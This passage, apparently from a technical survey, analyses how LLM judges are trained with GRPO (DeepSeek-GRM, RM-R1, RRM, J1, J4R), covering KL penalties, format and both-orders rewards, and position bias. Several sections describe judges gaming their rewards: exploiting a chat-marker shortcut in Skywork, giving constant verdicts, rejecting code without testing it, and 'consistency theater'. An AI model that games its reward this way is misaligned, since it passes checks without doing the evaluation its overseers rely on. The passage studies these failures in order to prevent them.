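where A is the advantage, β the KL coefficient and k the same probability ratio as in the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes an expected tag with probability 0.98, while the judge's probability has slipped to 0.49. Then k is 2, and the penalty adds 0.08 to the push whenever the judge writes the tag. If the probability has slipped to 0.098, k is 10 and the penalty adds 0.72. With DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, the additions would be only 0.001 and 0.009.

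DeepSeek-GRM trained with four rollouts per group, so a nonzero advantage always has a magnitude of 0.58, 1 or 1.73. With a KL coefficient of 0.08, the KL penalty can therefore be large enough to counteract the reward once the output format starts to break down, but a coefficient of 0.001 is too small for that. When all four rollouts earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the update.

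This substitute can only preserve a format that the reference model already uses. It also discourages every departure from the reference model, including better reasoning, whereas a format reward applies only to the tags.

The evidence for the larger coefficient is about accuracy across domains. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few kinds of question, such as the Chat part of RewardBench and the Harmlessness part of another benchmark, RMB, and showed biases towards other domains. Liu and colleagues don't report the scores for each coefficient, the number of badly formatted outputs or a comparison with a format reward. They tried no value above 0.08, so a larger one might have worked better. The biases they describe are between domains, so the search provides no evidence about position bias.

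### RM-R1 and its cold-start variant

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a family of pairwise judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In its main version, the judge first decides whether a question is a chat task or a reasoning task. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria, and for reasoning, it solves the problem itself before looking at the two answers. Its output ends with A or B inside answer tags. The reward is +1 if that letter matches the preference label and −1 otherwise.

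RM-R1 left out a format reward because its models had already learned to format their responses before reinforcement learning began. Adding one made no significant difference to performance. RM-R1 also used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, whereas DeepSeek-GRM used a strong KL penalty. A judge that has already learned the format well apparently needs neither a format reward nor a strong KL penalty, although RM-R1 still gives a reward of −1 to any output without a readable verdict.

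The models had learned the format through distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's outputs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Qwen models on about 8,700 written judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. For those, OpenAI's o3 received the faulty judgment and the right answer and wrote a corrected version. This resembles hinted sampling and carries the same risk that the reasoning only justifies an answer the model was given. Other versions of RM-R1 started from reasoning models that DeepSeek had already distilled and skipped this fine-tuning.

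Chen and colleagues also trained "cold-start" judges, which went straight from the ordinary Qwen model to reinforcement learning. Their reward had two terms:

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 if the format is correct, otherwise 0)

The 14-billion-parameter cold-start judge's outputs grew steadily longer, and then its reward fell sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. The distilled judge, trained with rewards of +1 and −1, improved smoothly throughout.

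The comparison doesn't show that the format term caused the collapse, because the stable judge had a different reward and had also been through distillation, and either change could have made the difference. Chen and colleagues' basic cold-start setting also used a plainer prompt, with no instructions about criteria or types of task. Isolating the reward's effect would take two runs from the same distilled model, one with each reward. The closest evidence is their remark that adding a format reward made no significant difference, which suggests that the reward was not the cause.

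When every rollout in a group uses the tags, GRPO cancels the format term, and the cold-start reward has exactly the same effect as the main one. The two rewards have different effects only when some rollouts break the format. One example is a group of seven rollouts with five correct verdicts, one wrong verdict in the right format, and one output with no readable verdict.

| Output | Main reward | Advantage | Cold-start reward | Advantage |
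|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (five rollouts) | +1 | +0.63 | 2 | +0.59 |
| Wrong, right format | −1 | −1.58 | 1 | −0.78 |
| No readable verdict | −1 | −1.58 | 0 | −2.16 |

The format term shifts the penalty from the wrong verdict to the broken output, which should, if anything, help keep the formatting from breaking down. The cold-start curve shows the sum of the verdict and format terms, so a fall in it could mean worse verdicts, broken tags or both.

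The cold-start judges were better than the late collapse suggests. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model. All three cold-start versions used the two-term reward.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Cold start, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
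| Cold start, with criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Cold start, with criteria and task types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| RM-R1 (distilled first) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement here, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. The last step, which changes both the starting model and the reward, adds only 0.6 points, and chance alone could produce that difference on RewardBench's roughly 3,000 pairs. Distillation helps most clearly on Chat, where every cold-start judge did worse than the untrained model. Chat was also one of the categories where DeepSeek-GRM collapsed when its KL penalty was too small, so this kind of training may be especially likely to harm a model's judgments of ordinary conversation.

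A separate comparison gives better evidence for the correctness reward itself. Chen and colleagues trained two judges from the same distilled model, using the same labels. They fine-tuned one to output the right letter without reasoning and trained the other, RM-R1, with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned judge averaged 77.8 over three benchmarks, and RM-R1 averaged 81.2. On RewardBench they scored 91.2 and 91.4, so nearly all of the difference came from the other two benchmarks.

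### Reward Reasoning Models

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same reward, +1 for choosing the better answer and −1 otherwise. RRM judges compare two answers at a time, and their prompt does not allow ties. They started from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and trained on about 420,000 preference pairs, some labeled by GPT-4o and some with checkable answers.

RRM's 7-billion-parameter judge kept improving in every part of RewardBench, with no sign of overfitting even in extended training. This fits the idea that a judge trains more stably if it can already reason well. But the reward could also explain the stability, since RRM's had no format term either.

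The RRM paper compares its judge with DirectJudge, which was trained on the same data and base models but without written reasoning. With 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench and DirectJudge 90.4. RRM scored 98.3 on the reasoning questions, against 90.9 for DirectJudge, but only 81.1 on the Chat Hard questions, against 85.1. With 7 billion parameters, RRM scored 10.5 points higher than DirectJudge on reasoning and 4.8 points lower on safety. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore seems to produce reasoning that helps most when an answer can be worked out, and that may do harm when the choice is more a matter of judgment.

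### Why 1 and 0 have the same effect as +1 and −1

Under standard GRPO, a reward of −1 for a wrong verdict does not make the judge more cautious than a reward of 0 would, because the normalisation cancels any change of scale. For example, in a group of seven rollouts, the number that RM-R1 used, with five correct verdicts, each rollout gets the same advantage whether wrong verdicts receive −1 or 0.

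| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.714 | 0.452 | +0.63 | −1.58 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.429 | 0.904 | +0.63 | −1.58 |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The formula doesn't include the reward values, so any two values give the same advantages as long as the correct verdict gets the higher one.

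Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation, as does the derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). The advantages in the example are then +0.59 and −1.46, again under both schemes.

The equivalence breaks down in three situations:

- Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, a change in the scale of the rewards then survives. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give advantages twice as large as 1 and 0, and the KL penalty would be weaker by comparison.
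- Without subtraction of the mean, a reward of 0 leaves a wrong rollout alone and a reward of −1 makes it less likely.
- A third reward value, for example for a correctly formatted wrong verdict, changes the relative gaps between rollouts, as in the cold-start example.

J1's developers later tested negative rewards and format rewards in practice.

### Lucky guesses

A judge that guesses between two answers gets the full correctness reward half the time. Suppose that four of a judge's eight rollouts find the real flaw in an answer and choose correctly, while the other four guess and two of those guesses are right. GRPO then gives each of the six correct verdicts an advantage of +0.58, so it reinforces the two lucky guesses as strongly as the four sound judgments. The two wrong guesses get −1.73.

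Training still favours sound reasoning on average. The four guesses have an average advantage of −0.58, against +0.58 for the careful rollouts, a difference of 1.15. On a mathematics problem, where all four guesses would almost certainly fail, the difference would be 2. DeepSeek-GRM's examples with several answers also give a larger difference than pairs do, since a guess among four answers succeeds only a quarter of the time. The worst case is a pair so hard that all the rollouts are guesses. GRPO then reinforces whichever arguments happened to end in the right letter.

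A verdict can be close to a guess, as in one of RRM's published judgments, where the instruction could have meant exponentiation or multiplication. The judge first called exponentiation more probable, which favoured one answer, then leaned towards multiplication and chose the other. In training, an output like this would get +1 or −1 depending on which reading the judge favoured when it stopped.

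A correct verdict can also rest on partly wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues published two judgments of the same pair of answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The cold-start judge assessed relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and correctly chose a longer explanation of seven symptoms. But it faulted the list for including vision loss, a recognised complication of the disease. It also called the seven symptoms more representative, although they leave out jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, two typical symptoms that the list includes. A reward for the correct verdict would reinforce these mistakes along with the sensible decision to check accuracy.

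*VeriCUA* (2026) describes the same limitation in a judge that checks whether a software agent has completed its task. The judge can decide from the evidence it already has or probe further. A correctness-only reward gives a correct verdict the same score either way, so *VeriCUA* adds a term that depends on whether the judge probed. Several later reward functions depend directly on the written reasoning.

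Wrong labels make the problem worse, because GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. If six of seven rollouts reason well and disagree with a wrong label, the one that agrees gets an advantage of +2.45 and each of the other six gets −0.41. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves a more general version of this. With two-valued rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) on each prompt instead of the success rate p. Raising agreement with the label from 0% to 10% therefore increases the objective about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Label quality is a concern in these datasets. Liu and colleagues, for example, relabelled part of one collection because of quality problems.

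Some shortcuts are much more accurate than guessing. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the pairs in Skywork, a popular preference dataset, the rejected answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn and the preferred answer did not. A judge could get all of these pairs right by looking for the marker, and it would earn the full correctness reward. Chen and colleagues removed these pairs before training.

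They also offer a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning should discourage shortcuts more than imitation does. Let δ be the share of training pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong verdict. With a reward of 1 or 0, a perfect judge earns 1 on average and the shortcut earns 1 − δ, so giving up the shortcut gains δ. The gain is smaller with imitation because the filtered examples contain fewer cases where the shortcut fails. The argument is sound but limited. For the marker in the Skywork pairs, δ is zero, so no method of training on those pairs alone would discourage its use. The argument also shows only that the better judge earns more reward, not that GRPO can produce that judge from a given starting point.

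### Constant verdicts

For example, a judge that always picks the first answer is wrong half the time if the first answer is better in half the pairs, so δ is 0.5 and the judge has much room to improve. But, as with JudgeLRM, all its rollouts on any one pair earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Programs usually skip such groups, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes. Then only the KL penalty, if the program still applies it, pulls the judge back towards the reference model's more varied verdicts.

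Subtracting the group mean removes the learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested an alternative that uses +1 and −1 directly as the advantages, so a group of wrong answers still pushes the model away from them. In one training run with mean subtraction and groups of four, 69% of the recorded groups gave no learning signal. The alternative scored 45.4 percentage points higher than mean subtraction with groups of four, but only about four points higher with groups of eight (85.8% against 81.7%). DeepSeek-GRM also used groups of four, but its developers removed prompts that a smaller model had judged correctly three times out of three, which should have made unanimous groups less common.

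Before a judge becomes completely one-sided, the balance of the labels determines which way it drifts. Suppose a judge ignores the answers and says "first" in five of every seven rollouts. When the first answer is better, the "first" rollouts get +0.63 and the "second" rollouts get −1.58. When the second is better, the signs are reversed. These effects cancel if each answer is better equally often, but if the first is better in six pairs out of ten, training steadily moves the judge towards always saying "first". It then gives the correct verdict on 60% of the training pairs while ignoring the answers.

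Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge to decide whether a competitive-programming solution would pass its official tests, and gave it tools for running the code. In their training data, 85% of the programs were faulty. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool use rose from 45% to above 70%. The judge was apparently learning to reject programs without testing them.

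Their final reward gives only 0.05 for a correct rejection by itself, and most of the remaining credit requires an input that makes the program fail. A judge that always rejected programs without offering such an input would average about 0.04 instead of 0.85. One that always accepted them would average 0.15, since a correct acceptance still earns the full reward of 1 without any evidence.

Pairwise judges have no equivalent of a failing input for most questions, but their developers can balance the labels by showing every pair in both orders. Always answering "first" then earns an average reward of zero, but training still doesn't discourage it. The two orders are separate prompts with separate groups, so a judge that always answers "first" gets seven rewards of +1 in one group and seven of −1 in the other. Because the rewards within each group are identical, all fourteen advantages are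 zero.

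## J1, May 2025: rewarding the correct verdict in both orders

Even when a judge is trained on both orders of a pair, GRPO doesn't compare the two verdicts if it scores each order in a separate group. J1, which Meta released in May 2025, added a reward that the judge gets only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Meta also tried a pointwise judge.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion. They used 22,000 synthetic preference pairs, compared with 237,000 for DeepSeek-GRM, and sampled five rollouts per prompt.

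### The two rewards

Each training batch contains every pair twice, once as (question, A, B) and once as (question, B, A). J1's correctness reward is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. The both-orders reward is 1 if both verdicts are correct and 0 otherwise. An agreement reward is positive whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, even if that answer is the worse one. The table shows the reward for each possible outcome on one pair.

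| Verdict with better answer first | Verdict with better answer second | Correctness, summed over both orders | Both-orders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the correctness reward, the both-orders reward gives no credit for a flipped verdict.

### How to match rollouts from the two orders

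The both-orders rule applies to a pair of verdicts, one from each order, but J1 samples five verdicts in each order, and the rule doesn't specify how to pair them. A program could pair them one to one, matching the first rollout in one order with the first in the other, and so on. A judge that favours the first position might be right in four of its five rollouts when the better answer comes first, but in only one of five when it comes second.

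| Rollout | Better answer first | Better answer second | Both-orders reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Both groups now have one reward of 1 and four of 0, so rollout 2 gets an advantage of +2 in each order and the others get −0.5. The correctness reward would give the same advantages when the better answer is second. When the better answer is first, it would give +0.5 to the four correct rollouts and −2 to the wrong one. The both-orders reward instead gives −0.5 to the wrong rollout and to three of those correct ones, which shrinks the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts from 2.5 to 0.625.

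The both-orders reward concentrates training on the order in which the judge is weaker. If the judge is right with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, independent rollouts earn this reward with probability p₁p₂. When p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, a small increase in p₂ raises the product four times as much as an equal increase in p₁. Under the correctness reward, both increases raise the expected reward by the same amount.

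One-to-one matching is noisy, because a sound judgment can go unrewarded when it happens to be paired with a wrong one. Each correct rollout could instead earn the share of correct verdicts in the other order, but standard GRPO cancels this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. In the example, correct rollouts with the better answer first would earn 0.2 and the wrong one 0, which again gives advantages of +0.5 and −2, the same as for plain correctness. The other order would matter only if it had no correct verdicts, because every reward would then be zero.

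A milder option adds the both-orders reward to the correctness reward. With the better answer first, rollout 2 would get a reward of 2, rollouts 1, 3 and 4 would get 1, and rollout 5 would get 0. The three correct rollouts with wrong partners would have an advantage of zero instead of −0.5. Whitehouse and colleagues say that rewards for correctness, consistency and score order jointly train J1, which may mean that they add the rewards together in this way.

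*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) used a more elaborate way of matching for a judge of answers that contain images. The judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks the claims against its descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the answers. It writes 32 such outputs for each pair of answers. The training program copies each output, swaps the two answers and all references to them in the judge's notes, and deletes the evaluation and scores. The judge then writes a new evaluation and new scores.

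Each rollout is therefore tested against its own reasoning instead of an unrelated partner's. But the judge wrote its notes with the answers in their original order. If it examined the first answer more closely, the swapped copy contains the same uneven notes, and the test can miss the bias.

These matching methods help little once a judge always picks the same position. With J1's both-orders reward, all ten of the judge's rollouts on a pair get a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead puts rollouts from the two orders into one group.

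### Comparing the rewards on four judges

Four hypothetical judges illustrate what each reward favours. The first always picks the first answer, and the second flips a coin. The third picks the longer answer, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. The fourth, a careful judge, is right 80% of the time in each order, independently of whether it is right in the other. Every pair appears in both orders, and the figures are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

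| Judge | Correctness | Both-orders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Longer wins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The careful judge is right in both orders on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and wrong in both on 4%, so its two verdicts agree on 68% of pairs. The length rule picks the same answer in either order, so a reward for agreement alone would score it far higher than the careful judge. Some later developers still used agreement rewards because they need no labels.

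The both-orders reward ranks the four judges sensibly, but by a narrow margin. A judge that is right with probability a, independently in each order, earns a² on average, so it beats the length rule only if its accuracy is above about 77.5%. At 75% it would earn 0.56, less than the length rule's 0.60, although it is right far more often. Real judges probably earn more than a², because their errors cluster on hard pairs. For example, a judge with 80% accuracy earns 0.64 if its errors are independent, but 0.70 if it is always right on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest.

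Kumar and colleagues describe their reward as an extension of J1's, but it rewards correctness and consistency separately. A correct verdict earns 1, picking the same response after the swap earns another 1 even if that response is the wrong one, and format earns up to 0.2. Leaving format aside, a consistent mistake earns 1, the same as a correct but inconsistent verdict. The length rule would average 1.6 and the careful judge 1.48. The careful judge would score higher only if its consistency were above 80%, which is plausible in MJ1, where both verdicts share the same notes.

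MJ1's training reduced its preference for the first position. Before this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, even though the labels were balanced. Afterwards, the split was nearly even, but an even split doesn't prove that the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge could earn the reward through "consistency theater", coherent reasoning that reverses correctly but ignores the images. But they have some evidence that consistency is related to looking at the images, because an untrained model was most consistent when it saw the correct images, less so with a blank square, and least with images from other examples.

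### Results for the 8-billion-parameter judge

Whitehouse and colleagues compared three ways of training a pairwise judge from Llama-3.1-8B. The first used each pair in a single random order, the second used both orders with the correctness reward, and the third used the both-orders reward. They tested the judges on the 12,700 pairs in PPE Correctness, whose labels come from checkable answers, and the 350 pairs in JudgeBench.

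| PPE Correctness | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 54.7 / 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Single-order data | 58.3 / 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both-order data | 59.2 / 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both-orders reward | 58.4 / 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

| JudgeBench | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 67.4 / 42.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
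| Single-order data | 48.3 / 59.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both-order data | 63.1 / 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both-orders reward | 52.3 / 64.6 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

On PPE Correctness, adding the second order to the training data barely changed consistency, as expected when GRPO treats the orders separately. The both-orders reward cut the flip rate by 8.1 points and raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points. The test set has 12,700 pairs, so sampling error can't explain changes of that size.

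But the judge's average single-order accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.3%, so it didn't get better at telling good answers from bad ones. Counting the pairs it judged correctly in both orders, in one, or in neither shows more fully what changed.

| PPE Correctness | Right in both orders | Right in exactly one | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-order data | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 |
| Both-orders reward | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
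| Change | +4.8 | −10.6 | +5.8 |

Fewer verdicts depended on the order, but the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose slightly more than the share judged correctly in both. The reward function allows this because, by itself, it gives 0 both when the verdict changes with the order and when both verdicts are wrong, so a judge can give up its one correct verdict on a difficult pair without losing any reward. Among pairs judged correctly in both orders or in neither, the share judged correctly fell from about 65% to 62%, so a consistent verdict became slightly weaker evidence of correctness.

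The judge trained on both orders was right in exactly one order for 39.4% of pairs, but only 36.8% counted as flips. With two possible verdicts, these figures should be equal. Outputs with no readable verdict would explain the difference, because a missing verdict is wrong but doesn't count as a flip. For the judge trained with the both-orders reward, the figures are 28.8% and 28.7%, and on JudgeBench they are 26.1% and 26.0%. If so, this judge almost always gave a readable verdict, and having fewer unreadable ones accounts for about a quarter of the drop from 39.4% to 28.8%.

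The accuracy results are better on JudgeBench, but the position-bias results are worse. The both-orders reward raised position-consistent accuracy by 3.4 points, or about 12 pairs, and average single-order accuracy from 57.3% to 58.5%. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two orders stayed at about 12 points but reversed direction.

That difference isn't due to chance. The judge got roughly 91 pairs right in only one order, about 67 of them in the second listed order and about 24 in the first. If it had no overall preference for a position, these numbers should be about equal. The both-orders reward reduced the number of verdicts that depended on position, but the judge still favored one position, now the opposite of the one it favored before.

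J1's best-known 8B results seem to come from a judge trained without the reward for correct verdicts in both orders. In the main results, J1-Llama-8B scores 59.2% on PPE Correctness and 42.0% on JudgeBench, the same figures reported for the judge that was trained on both orders but without this reward. The version accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 still has these scores. They are probably not evidence for the both-orders reward.

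### Scores instead of a verdict

The developers also trained pairwise judges that score each answer from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1. The reward for these judges depends on whether the better answer gets the higher score. Unlike JudgeLRM's reward, it uses no reference scores from another model and gives no bonus for a wide margin, so scores of 7.1 and 7.0 earn as much as scores of 10 and 0. A third version gives both the scores and a letter verdict.

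Scores made little difference to accuracy. Over five benchmarks, the 8B judge averaged 61.8 with a verdict alone, 61.3 with scores alone and 59.7 with both. Most of the combined version's drop comes from FollowBenchEval, an instruction-following test with only 205 pairs, where it scored 41.0 instead of 48.3. Unlike a verdict alone, a score lets a user rank many answers and see how strongly the judge prefers one.

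One version of the 32B model can score answers either pairwise or pointwise. When it scored two answers together, it used fewer distinct scores and put larger gaps between the better and worse answers than when it scored them separately, even though nothing in its reward encouraged larger gaps. Direct comparison can therefore widen margins by itself, so a judge's wide margins aren't good evidence that a confidence bonus like JudgeLRM's caused them.

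### A pointwise judge trained from pairwise labels

Pointwise J1 removes position bias by scoring one answer per prompt. The training data contain no correct scores, only labels marking which of two answers is better, so the developers had the judge score the two answers in separate prompts and then compared the scores. The reward is 1 if the better answer scored higher and 0 otherwise, including when the scores tie.

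The matching problem recurs here because a rollout's reward depends on which rollout it is matched with. Suppose five rollouts score the better answer 8, 7, 8, 6 and 8, and five others score the worse answer 7, 8, 6, 7 and 5. If the program matches them in that order, the first, third and fifth comparisons succeed. The first and fourth rollouts for the worse answer both gave it a 7, but the first earns 1 and the fourth earns 0.

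*IRPM* (2026), a later method for training pointwise judges, avoids this by comparing each score with the whole opposite group. In this example, one simple version would set each rollout's reward to the share of comparisons it wins. A 7 for the worse answer is lower than three of the five opposing scores, so both rollouts would get 0.6. A 5 would get 1 and an 8 would get 0. GRPO doesn't cancel this average the way it did for verdicts, because the average varies with the rollout's own score.

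*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) proves that the better answer wins more than half of such comparisons exactly when the judge's underlying score for it is higher, provided the random errors in the scores are independent, continuous, and symmetric around zero. Continuous errors practically never produce ties, but J1's scale allows only 101 values, so its scores can tie.

The result can fail when scores tie. Suppose a judge gives the better answer a score of 8 with probability 0.6 and 7 otherwise, and gives the worse answer 8 with probability 0.4 and 7 otherwise. The better answer has the higher average score, but it wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons. It loses 16%, and the other 48% are ties.

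Pointwise J1 had much higher position-consistent accuracy than pairwise J1. The table gives results on PPE Correctness, including those Whitehouse and colleagues published for 32B judges. The multitask judge is a single model trained on both pointwise and pairwise judging. The last column gives the pairwise judges' average single-order accuracy and, for the pointwise judges, the accuracy they would have if ties were broken at random.

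| Judge | Right in both orders, or higher score for the better answer | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, both-order data | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| 8B pairwise, both-orders reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 32B pairwise | 65.2 | 14.5 | 74.4 |
| 32B pointwise | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| 32B multitask, used pairwise | 67.0 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
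| 32B multitask, used pointwise | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

The 8B pointwise judge leads by about ten points in the first column, but there is almost no difference in the last column, so both kinds of judge are about equally good at telling which answer is better. The pointwise judge scores higher on the strict measure because it fails to decide on only 9.4% of pairs, while the best 8B pairwise judge changes its verdict on 28.7% when the answers are swapped.

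A user can run a pairwise judge in both orders and treat reversals as ties. This takes two prompts, the same as scoring two answers separately. The 8B judge trained with the both-orders reward would then be right on 43.9% of pairs and wrong on about 27%. The pointwise judge is right on 53.8%, tied on 9.4% and wrong on 36.8%. A user who can set doubtful pairs aside might prefer the pairwise judge, but one who needs a decision on nearly every pair has good reason to choose the pointwise judge. The pointwise judge also needs fewer judgments for long lists. Ten answers take ten pointwise judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

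Pointwise scoring removes only the effect of answer order. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores would still be just as biased, and it would pass any swap test. A pointwise judge also has no second answer to compare against, and J1's pointwise outputs were correspondingly shorter, at around 300 to 400 tokens, while most pairwise judges settled at about 500.

Ties can hide differences the judge can detect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with GPT-5 as a prompted judge. When scoring answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. The experimenters then asked it to compare the answers directly in 3,662 tied pairs where one was better, still allowing a tie. GPT-5 chose an answer in 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy, so most of those ties came from coarse scores.

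A tie can also better reflect a judge's preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two smaller prompted judges gave competing answers nearly equal scores, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Yet their pairwise verdicts often changed, including on questions with almost no gap in the scores. When forced to choose, the judges picked winners inconsistently because they had little or no preference. In J1's test pairs, one answer is always better, so a tie counts as a failure.

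Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 32 judgments per prompt from the 70B judges. They averaged the pointwise judge's scores and took a majority vote of the pairwise judge's verdicts.

| 70B judge on PPE Correctness | One judgment | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Pointwise | 65.0 | 74.8 |

The pointwise judge gained 9.8 points and overtook the pairwise judge, which gained 0.8. Averaging can separate two answers, at 8.2 and 7.8 for example, that would tie at 8 on a single whole-number score, and it smooths out an occasional odd score. A majority vote doesn't correct a consistent preference for one position, because that preference affects all 32 votes. The exact size of the pointwise gain is uncertain because the published scores for its five categories average 77.8, not the reported 74.8. One figure is probably a misprint,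 but the pointwise judge is ahead either way.

### Negative and format rewards

The developers also tested penalizing wrong verdicts and giving extra reward for correct formatting. They trained the 8B pairwise judge with each change and evaluated it on five benchmarks. The PPE column here covers a wider set than PPE Correctness, and the last column is the mean of the other five.

| Reward | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | Mean |
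|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 for wrong | 59.8 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Negative reward for wrong | 59.6 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
| Added format reward | 59.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 61.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best and that either addition slightly worsens the judge. The evidence is weak. The negative reward's lower mean comes entirely from FollowBenchEval, where it scored 6.3 points lower, a difference of 13 of 205 pairs. Without that benchmark, both means are 65.2. On JudgeBench, the negative reward did better by about 10 of 350 pairs.

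There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the result, since rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages under standard GRPO as rewards of +1 and −1. The two training runs should therefore have differed only by chance, unless the program treated an unreadable verdict differently from a wrong one. If they did differ only by chance, the gaps between their scores are a rough measure of how much J1's results vary from run to run. The gaps are 0.2 points on PPE, about 3 on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, and 6 on FollowBenchEval.

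By that measure, the format reward had no detectable effect, except perhaps on PPE, where it lowered the score by half a point. This fits RM-R1's finding that a format reward made no significant difference to a judge that already used the format. There is also reason to doubt the both-orders reward's 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench by the same measure, but its 4.8-point gain on PPE Correctness is far larger than the variation on PPE.

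A bonus for more varied output did more harm, lowering the 8B judge's mean to 59.3. Early trials with the bonus also produced longer, more repetitive judgments. Removing the KL penalty lowered the mean by only 0.7 points, to 61.1. The developers kept a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the 8B judge but set it to zero for the 70B judge to let it explore more.

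## J4R, May 2025: comparing the two orders inside one training group

J4R is a 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge from Salesforce. It came out in the same month as J1 and addresses the same problem, that GRPO never compares a judge's verdicts across the two orders of a pair. While J1 changed the reward, Xu and colleagues kept a simple reward for J4R and changed how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. They published the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

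### Harder pairs, less consistent verdicts

The idea came from a comparison of 11 judges on four benchmarks. Three cover helpfulness and safety, long answers to open questions, and summaries. The fourth, JudgeBench, requires reasoning to choose the better answer. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench than on the others, and Xu and colleagues conclude that judges guess when pairs are hard.

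The link between difficulty and inconsistency is partly arithmetic. A judge that is right in both orders on 90% of pairs can be inconsistent on at most 10%, so a judge can be inconsistent on many pairs only if the benchmark is hard for it.

Guessing doesn't fully explain the flips either. A judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer in both orders on 50% of pairs. CompassJudger-7B, the model from which the main version of J4R was trained, did so on 68.6% of pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 hard pairs that Xu and colleagues built. Its accuracy, averaged over the two orders, works out to only about 53%, so it must often have preferred the wrong answer in both orders.

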